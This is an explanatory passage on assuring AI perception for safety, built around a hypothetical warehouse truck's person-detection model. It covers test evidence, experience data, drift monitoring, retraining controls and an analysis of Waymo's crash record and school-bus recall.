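Another option is to claim lower reliability for the model. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that never allowed engineers to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. If the truck's manufacturer claimed a miss probability of 10⁻⁴ per encounter, it would need 30,000 encounters without a miss, which one truck would complete in about four months.

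Something else must then provide the remaining factor of 1,000. A laser scanner could do so if it detected at least 999 of every 1,000 people whom the model misses. Showing this takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, all involving people whom the model misses. If the model misses one person in 10,000, the trucks would have to meet 30 million people to collect those trials, so the original problem returns. Testers can stage the cases instead, and they can argue from physics that a scanner measures distance and does not need to recognise people. They still have to look for weaknesses that the scanner shares with the model. For example, a very dark coat reflects little laser light, so they should measure the scanner's range on that material.

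A simpler option is to give the whole safety function to a separate protective system without AI. Littlewood and Strigini recommend isolating safety functions in separate, simple subsystems because these are easier to evaluate. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar arrangement for cars, in which one channel drives, a second checks its output, and a third takes over with a minimal-risk manoeuvre. This helps only if the checking channel is easier to assure than the driving channel. In their example, the checking channel is itself a classifier and needs the same kind of statistical evidence.

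### The IET's three steps

By the same logic, the IET advises applying the existing standards, justifying an equivalent where they do not fit, or confining the AI to uses that do not affect safety.

Applying the standards works for the truck's brakes and would work for a laser scanner, but not for the model. The IET accepts that developers will have to use alternative safety arguments where the standards fall short, and recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. For the model, an equivalent argument would have to combine evidence about the data, results for each condition and a very long trial. A manufacturer with no fleet in service is unlikely to have run a long enough trial.

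The remaining option is confinement, where the scanner stops the truck for any object in its path and the model only makes the truck more efficient, for instance by slowing it early when people are near so that it needs fewer emergency stops. If the model fails to detect someone, the truck approaches them too fast, but the scanner still stops it as long as the engineers have set the scanner's range for full speed.

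The separation has to be maintained in daily use. A scanner that stops the truck for every pallet is a nuisance, and the operator may ask the manufacturer to let the truck ignore any object that the model classifies as a pallet. If the manufacturer agrees, a person whom the model mistakes for a pallet no longer has any protection, and evidence from 30 million encounters is again needed for the model.

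## Experience data collected in service

The manufacturer can learn how often the truck fails in real warehouses only from experience data, the records collected in service. This is true whether the truck relies on its model alone or also on a laser scanner. Someone has to decide in advance what the truck will save, because images it has deleted can't be recovered.

### What a record must contain

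Suppose a truck almost hits a visitor in a dark coat, and the visitor complains. To reconstruct the failure, an investigator needs the following:

- The inputs, meaning the images as the model received them. The camera's own copies would not reveal a preprocessing fault such as swapped colours.
- The outputs, including the scores. A score of 0.49 for "person" suggests that the threshold of 0.5 is slightly too high, while a score of 0.02 suggests that the model cannot recognise the coat at all.
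- The versions of the software and the model, together with the configuration file that sets the threshold.
- The state of the system, such as the truck's speed, its load, the results of its self-tests and any command to the brakes.
- The outcome, including how close the truck came to the visitor.
- The exposure, which is the number of hours the truck has worked and, if possible, the number of people it has met.

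Calculating a failure rate requires a measure of exposure, such as distance travelled, as well as a count of failures. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of research by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, lists crashes of automated cars in the United States from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police. Waymo had 89, its rival Cruise had 50 and Zoox had 10. Only Waymo publishes how far its driverless cars travel, so there is no way to tell whether 50 crashes was a lot for the distance Cruise's cars covered.

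Reports can also leave out facts that their writers knew. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined reports that operators of automated cars filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Each report has coded fields and a free-text description. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. In 46% of the 512 reports whose coded fields named a police agency, the description never mentioned the police and the model judged the crash not worth reporting. The same happened with 18% of the crashes in which an airbag deployed and 7.5% of those with an injury.

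The operators' wording also influenced the model. According to the coded points of contact, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them from the descriptions.

Even coded fields are unreliable if companies fill them in differently. When nobody was at the wheel, Waymo entered the operator type as "none", while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search of the 2021–2024 incidents for "none" would find 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. The truck's manufacturer should therefore define each field once for all warehouses and keep the images with the report.

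### What triggered recording misses

An uncompressed image of two million pixels, at three bytes per pixel, takes up six megabytes. At ten images a second, one truck produces about 5.2 terabytes a day. Compression reduces this a great deal, but an operator with 100 trucks is still unlikely to keep everything. The usual solution is triggered recording, in which the truck holds the last 30 seconds or so in memory and saves them only when a particular event occurs.

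The event that triggers recording determines which failures the manufacturer can find out about. If a truck saves images only when it makes an emergency stop, it keeps the encounters in which the model detected somebody. When the model misses a visitor in a dark coat, the truck doesn't stop, so it overwrites the images half a minute later. Even 10,000 such recordings would show the model detecting a person every time, however many people it had missed.

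| Trigger | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | People detected late, false alarms | Anybody the model never detects |
| Shock sensor | Collisions | A person who jumps aside |
| Rejected image | Glare, a frozen camera | A dark coat in a perfectly good image |
| Report button for employees | Whatever they notice | Whatever they overlook or prefer not to report |
| Radio badge within a metre of a moving truck | Close passes, whether or not the model detected the person | Visitors without badges |

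Only the last two triggers can record a miss that ends without a collision, because neither depends on the model.

Recording at random times also avoids that dependence, but it is inefficient. At 10⁻³ missed people per hour, a fleet of 100 trucks running day and night misses 2.4 people a day. If the trucks save a random 1% of their running time, they capture one of these misses every 42 days on average, and somebody has to review 24 hours of video every day to find it. The badges would capture nearly all close passes, provided reception gives one to every visitor. Random recording is still useful because it can reveal kinds of failure that nobody designed a trigger for.

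### Two kinds of drift

A complete log can still become a poor guide to the future, because conditions change. If *x* is an input and *y* the correct output for it, drift can affect either of two probabilities:

- P(*x*), how often each kind of input occurs.
- P(*y* | *x*), how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input.

A change in P(*x*) is drift in the inputs. It can come from inside the system, for example when an ageing image sensor produces more noise or a plastic lens cover slowly turns yellow. A pallet that knocks a camera sideways also changes the images, but all at once. Drift can also come from outside the system, for example when winter makes the aisles darker, or when the operator buys new forklifts or replaces the orange vests with blue jackets.

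A change in P(*y* | *x*) is drift in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. The truck's model gives a dark shape beside a rack a score of only 0.03, because nearly all such shapes in its training images were tarpaulins. Suppose the warehouse stops using tarpaulins and hires contractors who wear dark overalls. The shapes look the same in the images and may be just as common as before, but most of them are now people, and the model still gives them 0.03. This kind of drift can also have an internal cause. If the camera's bracket sags over several months, the same position in the image comes to correspond to a different position on the floor.

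Sudden changes outside the system can be just as serious. When a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put traffic lights out, many Waymo cars stopped where they were and blocked major intersections (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*).

The IET's account of drift covers only changes in the input data. These are much easier to monitor because the truck already has the images. To detect a change in how the images relate to the correct answers, somebody has to find out what those answers were.

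### A drift test, step by step

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to check whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution. The truck's manufacturer could apply it to the average brightness of images, on the camera's scale from 0 to 255.

1. Draw 1,000 images from the period when the model passed its tests, each from a different encounter, and calculate the brightness of each one.
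2. Do the same with 1,000 images from the past month.
3. For every level of brightness, calculate the share of each sample at or below that level.
4. Find the level where the two shares differ most. Suppose this happens at 80, where the shares are 30% for the old images and 38% for the new ones. The test statistic, *D*, is then 0.08.
5. Compare *D* with the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. For samples of sizes *n* and *m*, this is approximately

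1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) ÷ (*n* × *m*)) = 1.36 × √(2,000 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 0.061.

Since 0.08 is above 0.061, the test raises an alarm.

The alarm means only that the brightness has probably changed. If the operator has installed better lamps, *D* may be 0.4 even though the model now detects people more reliably. Larger samples make such alarms more common. With 100,000 images in each sample, the threshold falls to 0.0061, so a shift of one percentage point triggers the alarm, whether or not it affects safety. Using successive images from the same encounter would cause even more alarms, because the formula is valid only for independent images.

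The test can also miss a dangerous change. Suppose visitors in dark coats increase from one in 10,000 people to one in 1,000. The truck now fails to stop ten times as often, 10⁻² times per hour instead of 10⁻³. But only 0.09% of the images have changed, so *D* can rise by at most 0.0009. Lowering the threshold to that level would require about 4.6 million images in each sample. At one image per encounter, 100 trucks would take six months to collect the second sample, and by then they would have missed thousands of people. If contractors in dark overalls replace tarpaulins, the brightness may not change at all.

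A better approach is to start from the hazard and monitor whatever would make the truck more dangerous. The receptionist could count the visitors in dark clothing, which takes almost no effort and would reveal a tenfold increase within weeks. To detect drift in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, somebody has to label a random sample of recent encounters, preferably using the badge records. Any real drift leads to retraining and new tests.

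### Near misses and other safety indicators

A safety indicator is a measurement that should change when the risk changes. Collisions are the most obvious one, but waiting for enough of them to calculate a rate takes too long. Near misses are more frequent. For the truck, a near miss could mean passing within a metre of a person without touching them. Other possible indicators are emergency stops, interventions by employees and the share of images that the truck rejects.

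Even near misses take time to accumulate. Suppose the truck has one near miss per 1,000 hours, and the manufacturer wants at least an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. If near misses occur independently, their number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, which the manufacturer can use to compare two plans.

| Hours observed | Near misses expected at the old rate | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a doubling |
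|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,100 | 9.1 | 15 or more | 4.5% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 16 or more | 4.9% | 84% |

The manufacturer therefore needs between 9,000 and 10,000 hours. A single truck running day and night takes more than a year, and a fleet of 100 takes about four days. But if the manufacturer repeats the check every four days, it will get about four false alarms a year.

The calculation also treats the old rate as known. If the manufacturer has to estimate it from an earlier period of the same length, each period must last nearly 20,000 hours.

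A fleet-wide average can hide a local problem. Suppose the 100 trucks are split equally among ten warehouses, and near misses double in one of them. The fleet's rate rises by only 10%, and detecting that rise with the same error rates takes about 640,000 truck-hours, or almost nine months. Analysing the affected warehouse's ten trucks separately would detect the doubling in about six weeks.

An indicator can improve as the truck becomes more dangerous. Suppose the software counts near misses using the model's detections. At first there is one near miss per 1,000 hours, and the model detects the person in 90% of them, so the log records 0.9 per 1,000 hours. Then the real rate doubles to two because the model has started to miss more people, and it detects the person in only 40% of near misses. The log now records 0.8, so a manager who reads only the log will conclude that safety has improved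 slightly.

A change in the reporting rule can have the same effect. In June 2025 NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds for automated cars, so counts of reported crashes from before and after that change are not comparable. A fleet's crash rate also depends on where it drives. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on comparable streets in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If a fleet with these crash rates moved from 10% of its driving in San Francisco to 50%, with the rest in Phoenix, its overall rate would rise from 2.4 to 4.3 without any change in how it drove in either city.

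### Proven in use

The indicators described so far warn of trouble, but manufacturers would also like to use a good operating record as evidence that a product is safe. The formal way to do this in functional safety is called "proven in use". A component is proven in use when an analysis of its past operation shows that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the safety function that will rely on it. For example, a plant could use a valve controller that has worked for years in similar plants, even if its maker did not develop it under IEC 61508. The standard sets conditions for this, which are much easier to meet for the valve controller than for the truck's model.

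| Condition | Difficulty for the truck's model |
|---|---|
| The component has a clearly specified and limited function | Nobody can write a full specification of what a person looks like |
| The record concerns one specific configuration | Each retraining produces a new configuration |
| The new conditions of use are the same as the old ones or close to them | Another warehouse has different lighting, clothing and visitors |
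| The records would have captured dangerous failures | A log of stops omits the people whom the model misses |
| The record is long enough for the required SIL | SIL 2 takes about 3 million hours without a failure |

Annex D of IEC 61508-7, the standard's overview of techniques, deals with this kind of evidence. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the third edition, lists a revision of the annex with new wording, explanations and examples. The vote on the third edition, which is to replace the second edition of 2010, closed on 13 November 2026. Clearer examples may stop some manufacturers from claiming too much for old components, but they can't make this evidence valid for a model that changes every month, because the hours of operation were recorded on a version that is no longer in use.

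The rule about configurations applies even to small updates, because a small update to a trained model may shift every parameter slightly and can change the model's behaviour anywhere. A programmer who changes one line of the braking software can often show which functions it affects, but nobody can do this for a million parameters. The model's record therefore starts again at zero after an update, though the brakes and their controller can keep their own record as long as the manufacturer leaves them unchanged.

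### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis provide the largest public record of an AI system in a safety-related role. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
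|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage in the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two cars to the human rate, while a collision involving a Waymo car usually adds only one to Waymo's. Across the United States there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

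The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over whether the car behind hits it.

The main independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the IIHS. They began with 1,692 reports on automated cars from mid-2021 to the end of 2024, and combined reports of the same crash, which left 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, and those that were not really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. The judgement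 is subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did.

According to Collision Repair Mag, this left Waymo with 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, compared with 900,509 in about 222 billion miles for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

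According to the IIHS, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate of about four crashes per million miles, two or three crashes would be normal over that distance, so one more or one fewer would change the result greatly. According to Waymo's own figures, which now cover 21 million miles in Austin, its cars had 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

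Waymo drove more than four fifths of its miles after the period the IIHS study covers, so the study supports the company's method and early record but cannot confirm its latest numbers.

### Under-reporting

All such comparisons depend on how many crashes people report. In the United States, about half of all crashes between human drivers and a third of those with injuries are never reported to the police, often because drivers fear higher insurance premiums. Operators of automated cars have to report even minor crashes. Comparing the two sets of records directly would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are.

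Waymo corrects its human benchmark for injury crashes by assuming that 32% of them go unreported. If *u* is the unreported share, then

true rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − *u*).

The benchmark of 3.77 therefore comes from a reported rate of about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68). Without the correction, Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between cities and that it cannot easily calculate a margin of error for the 32% estimate. It makes no correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so if some of those go unreported, its real advantage on those measures is greater than the table shows.

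Teoh and colleagues instead leave the crash figures for human drivers unadjusted and exclude driverless crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported. This avoids relying on a national estimate, but it depends on operators' descriptions, which Jang found often omit information about injuries, airbag deployment or police involvement.

For the truck, by contrast, under-reporting makes it look safer than it is, because nobody compares it with human drivers and the people it fails to detect go unrecorded. If the log contains only a tenth of the truck's failures, the same formula gives a true rate ten times the recorded one. But the manufacturer needs an independent estimate of *u* to apply the formula, and getting one would require the badges or staged trials.

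### Objections to the Waymo comparison

Some critics doubt Waymo's data. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo pointed to the crash and location data on its website. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses Liu's concern, although its mileage figures also come from Waymo. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the IIHS wants every operator to disclose its mileage and that Waymo supports better reporting.

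Liu also objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo and the IIHS both leave freeways out of the human figures, so the objection mainly limits where the result applies. It would be a serious flaw if the comparison were with all driving in the country. The record also provides no evidence about driving in snow, because Waymo's current cities get hardly any.

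A better objection is that many of the cars are empty. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so there is nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that its injury figures include everybody outside the car, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Jang estimates the effect of empty cars for automated cars in general. Among crashes above a certain severity, 28% of those with driverless cars involved an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. The share for occupied driverless cars was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. These shares measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. The objection therefore casts doubt on the exact size of the injury reduction, but does little to explain why airbags deploy so much less often.

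Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. By the time of Zipper's article, the cars had driven about 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated a rate of one death per 64 million miles from these figures, which is worse than the American average of one per 80 million.

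The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a rebuttal whose author's wife works at Waymo's sister company Google, objects that this compares different things. The first figure counts every fatal crash that involved a Waymo car, while the second divides all deaths by the miles of all vehicles, including both cars in a collision. If crashes are counted the same way for both, human drivers are involved in a fatal crash once per 56 million miles, slightly more often than Waymo. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths in 127 million miles. The rebuttal's arithmetic is right, but three reasonable ways of counting two crashes give such different results that none of them is very informative. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it does not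 yet have enough miles.

Waymo's crash record also reflects the work of remote staff, who can advise a car in ambiguous situations. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that safety claims should include information about their role. Waymo says an outside auditor found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. In an assurance case, the crash rate is evidence about the cars together with this support, so a company that copied only the software could not claim the same rate.

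The most important objection for functional safety concerns updates. Waymo adds up the miles driven by every version of its software. Koopman objects in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that projections from such mileage assume that an update never introduces a new defect. He told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo answers that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, that researchers routinely pool data from different versions of other safety systems, and that it tests and reviews each release separately before use.

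The pooled record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have, but much weaker evidence about a new version. Restarting the mileage count for each version may be practical for serious-injury crashes. At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, Waymo would need about 3 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that a new version has no more of them than human drivers. The company says its cars drive millions of miles a week, so this might take several weeks. For deaths, at one per 80 million miles, the same calculation gives 240 million miles, and Waymo would probably have released another version by then.

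Some failures would not appear in the crash rate under either method because the car doesn't hit anything. In December 2025, for example, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is always dangerous, even when no crash follows. Cummings suggested that a faulty update might be responsible, and Waymo did not address this directly.

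## Using experience data to retrain and retest

When a recording from service shows that the truck failed to detect a person, the manufacturer will want to use it to improve the model. Developers flag wrong predictions made in service, send them back for labelling, retrain the model and install the new version. Abbaspour and colleagues call this cycle a data flywheel. Developers expect each cycle to improve both the model and the data, but a careless one can make either worse.

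### One near miss, from recording to release

Suppose a visitor in a dark coat crosses an aisle, and a truck passes 60 centimetres away without slowing down. The visitor's radio badge triggers the truck to save the last 30 seconds of images, 300 in total.

An engineer first looks for the cause. The model's highest score for "person" was 0.2, the configuration file contains the correct threshold of 0.5, and the camera passed its self-tests, so the fault is in the model. If somebody had loaded the wrong configuration file, the truck would need the right file and no retraining. The engineer then searches the month's other recordings and finds 59 more close passes with people in dark clothes, across the fleet's ten warehouses.

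Labellers draw a box around each person, using the badge positions as a guide. They should not start from the model's output, because the model did not detect anyone there.

All the images from an event then go together into either the training set or the test set. The manufacturer decided in advance that eight warehouses supply training data and two supply test data. This visitor was at one of the eight, so the developers add the images to the existing training set, train several candidate versions and choose one using validation data. The test team then tests that version in every listed condition, including those unrelated to coats.

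The IET asks for an impact assessment before any change, covering side effects on other systems and operators. If the new version stops more often, for example, the trucks behind it will also brake more often. The test results show whether the engineers' expectations were right.

In the assurance case, the engineers replace the evidence that depends on the old parameters and keep the stopping distance calculation. They also have to correct the argument that the training data was sufficient, because the near miss is evidence against it. The manufacturer releases the new version only after these changes, starting with a few trucks.

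### When data changes role

The developers want the near miss in the training set so that the model learns from it, and the test team wants it in the test set to check that the model has learned. If it is in both, a pass proves little, because the model may have memorised the coat. Replaying the recording is still worthwhile, since a failure would show that the retraining had not worked.

The real test of the new model is how it performs on other events of the same kind. The two test warehouses might supply 12 of the 60 close passes. If the model detects all 12 people, the test team can claim with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 22% of such people, so the team also needs staged encounters. If there is only one real event, it is probably better to keep it for the test and stage the training examples, because volunteers can imitate a known failure but may not reproduce everything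 that caused it.

Recordings from service also have a skewed mix of cases. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 training images show a dark coat, and the developers add 100,000 images from emergency stops in which the old model detected somebody in a vest. The weight of the dark-coat images in the average error halves. The new images are real and correctly labelled, but they mostly train the model on cases it already handles.

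A second model can help choose the recordings. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Waymo uses a "Critic" model to flag poor driving in over 100 million driverless miles, and feeds these cases into a simulator for further training. Such a model can search far more driving than people could watch. But it cannot flag a mistake that it misclassifies as good driving, so its developers should check its output against a random sample reviewed by people.

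The truck's own decisions also influence what it learns from later. In the earlier example with 10 images of dark coats and 300 of tarpaulins, a weight of 30 on the coats made the truck stop for both. Suppose it now stops for another 300 tarpaulins in a month when no visitor wears a dark coat. Labellers correctly mark these images "no person", and the developers add them to the training set. The best score for a dark shape becomes

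(30 × 10) ÷ (30 × 10 + 600) ≈ 0.33.

The truck no longer stops for tarpaulins or for people in dark coats, so its emergency-stop trigger no longer saves recordings of either. The operator sees fewer false alarms and may well conclude that the update was a success.

### A fix in one condition, a fault in another

Even with balanced data, an update can break something that used to work. The truck's test team can find these regressions by testing the old and new versions on the same people and comparing the results for each person. The invented results below cover 1,000 people in each condition.

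| Condition | Missed by old version | Missed by new version | Newly missed | Newly detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Half hidden | 50 | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| Dark coat | 600 | 50 | 5 | 555 |

Total misses fall from 651 to 98, and the retraining has clearly worked for dark coats. But almost 99% of the people in the warehouse are in clear view. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, the estimated miss rate rises from 0.155% to 0.342%, so the new version may be more than twice as dangerous. That estimate depends on two people, and the team should test many more people in clear view before deciding.

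The row for half-hidden people shows how totals can hide a new fault. The new version misses five fewer people overall, but it misses 20 whom the old one detected. If 18 of those 20 are standing on ladders, the update has introduced a systematic fault.

The risk is greatest when developers save time by continuing to train the existing model on only the new images. The average error then excludes the old images, so nothing penalises the model for getting them wrong. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, at similar accuracy on a new task, language models trained on example answers lost more of their earlier abilities than models trained with rewards. The loss was greater the further training had shifted the model's outputs on the new task. An image detector may behave differently, but the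 truck's developers can easily measure how far an update shifts the detector's scores, and a large shift is a reason to test more.

Commercial products can regress too. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved between the same months. They attribute part of the drop to GPT-4 becoming less responsive to requests to reason step by step, so the ability may not have disappeared. The distinction hardly matters for a safety function, because a person whom a truck fails to detect is in the same danger whether its model has lost the ability to detect people or just didn't use it.

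### Controls on the cycle

Assigning events by site keeps the training and test sets separate, but the model may remain weak on conditions specific to the test warehouses because it never trains on their data. Assigning events by date avoids this problem. For example, events recorded before 1 March can go into the training set and those recorded after it into the test set. This also tests how well the model handles recent changes, though the same employees will appear in both sets.

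The test set should be sealed, meaning the developers see neither the images nor the results for individual people. Even a sealed set becomes less reliable over time. If the manufacturer tests a new version every month and rejects those that fail, the results gradually influence which changes it keeps. The warehouse also changes, so a test set from two years ago may contain no blue jackets. The test team should therefore add new events regularly and retire old ones, which can then go into training. To keep the results comparable, it should run both the old and the new version on each new test set.

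Each version of the model needs a matching version of the data, with a record of every event's truck, site, date, trigger, labeller and assigned set. If a batch turns out to have wrong labels, the developers can then find every model that trained on it. They also have to remove the batch, because if they only went back to an earlier model, the fault would return at the next retraining.

The IET suggests automating regression tests and running them against the original pass criteria. This prevents a developer from quietly relaxing a limit that the new version cannot meet. After a near miss, the manufacturer should add the new condition to the tests permanently, because a later update could undo the fix.

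A staged release limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. Five trucks running day and night for a week complete 840 hours. A fault that causes 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour has a 57% chance of causing at least one in that time, but a fault that causes 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the limit, has less than a 1% chance. The manufacturer can collect more evidence by running the new model on all 100 trucks while the old one still controls the brakes. That gives 16,800 hours a week without exposing anybody to the new model's mistakes, but comparing the two models' outputs won't reveal the people both miss.

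Each truck should keep the previous model so that it can revert if something goes wrong with the new one. It should also keep that model's configuration file, because a threshold chosen for one version may be wrong for another. Reverting also restores the old version's faults, so for some failures it is safer to stop the trucks.

### Learning while in operation

Online learning, in which a model adjusts its parameters during operation, would remove most of these controls. The IET considers it inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards, because a model that changes while the truck is driving leaves no time for the new assessment those standards require. The truck encounters a person about every six minutes, so a model that changed after every encounter would be replaced about that often.

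The IET also describes a deeper conflict between AI developers and safety engineers. Developers generally expect a system to improve as it receives new data, whereas safety engineers put great effort into making it work from the outset and treat every change as a possible source of new faults.

The truck would also have nobody to correct it. If it used its own outputs as labels, it would record a missed visitor as "no person" and become more confident in the mistake. An attacker could exploit this by feeding the model biased data, which the IET warns may cause drift. After a week, a fleet of 100 trucks would have 100 different models, so an investigator might be unable to reproduce a failure. The IET also asks who is responsible for behaviour that a product learns after delivery.

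Online learning is faster than a workshop cycle, which takes several weeks. Contractors who arrive on Monday in dark overalls would be unprotected until that cycle ends. However, the operator can give them orange vests that morning or slow the trucks down, without changing the model. Online learning is easier to justify for functions that don't affect safety, such as choosing the quickest route to a shelf.

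### Changes approved in advance

Medical device regulators have tried to speed up the cycle of retraining and retesting while still requiring tests. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes listed in the plan without applying to the FDA each time. Congress provided for such plans in 2022, and the FDA issued guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

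In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes and how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and install the update. It also sets the criteria that each new version must meet and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. A change outside the plan or to the device's intended use may need a new application. The manufacturer is not allowed to use the plan to release a version that fails the criteria.

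A similar plan for the truck could allow retraining on new kinds of clothing, with a maximum miss rate for each condition and a sealed test set controlled by a separate team. The plan would not cover driving outdoors, a higher speed or a new type of camera, because each would change the operating domain or the hazard analysis.

Such a plan is compatible with the IET's position, since every version must still pass its tests before use. The regulator approves the procedure in advance, which benefits safety. If every update needed months of review, a manufacturer might leave a known fault in service, or save up a year's changes and release them together, which would make any new fault harder to trace.

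The plan's weak point is that someone has to choose the tests before knowing what the update will break. The plan also does not reduce the evidence a function needs. The truck would still need 30 million encounters to support its SIL 2 claim, and no monthly procedure can include that many. Such a plan would therefore suit a truck with an independent laser scanner much better than one that relies on its model alone.

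### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, and other drivers must wait while children get on or off. Waymo designed its cars to wait for school buses, but also to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that these two behaviours came into conflict only after its software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how a different part of the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove past it because the software classified them as being in its way.

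An average score can hide this kind of regression, because the new prediction method may well have been better in ordinary traffic. A test that replayed encounters with stopped buses and checked that the car waited until the arm was back in could have caught it. Waymo does not say in the recall report whether it ran such a test.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus with its stop arm out, which the company later identified as the first known case. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about a Waymo car that drove around a bus near children who were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the regulator thought similar incidents had probably happened before. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter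 More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that cameras on the buses in Austin, Texas, recorded the violations. Like the radio badges in the warehouse, these cameras do not depend on the software they are checking.

Waymo's engineers found in October that its cars were passing school buses illegally. The company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall on 10 December. It linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions. By then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day. Waymo considered its correction sufficient and refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

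By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that at least four of them happened after the November update. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin, in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that it had meanwhile worked with the district to record buses with various light patterns. This targeted data collection was sensible, but it would not have prevented the best-documented violation.

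The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The November correction addressed the software's own wrong decisions to move, whereas this car acted on a wrong answer from a person. If a company reused that answer as a training label, a bus with active signals would enter the data as one without them.

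There may also be an older cause. Blad reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release Waymo blames. The changed prediction method cannot explain any violations that happened before 20 August.

Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. It also applauded the Austin district for reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year. Human drivers do badly, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the comparison needs violation rates. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered and which software version was running in each incident. With both answers, investigators could calculate a violation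 rate for every release.

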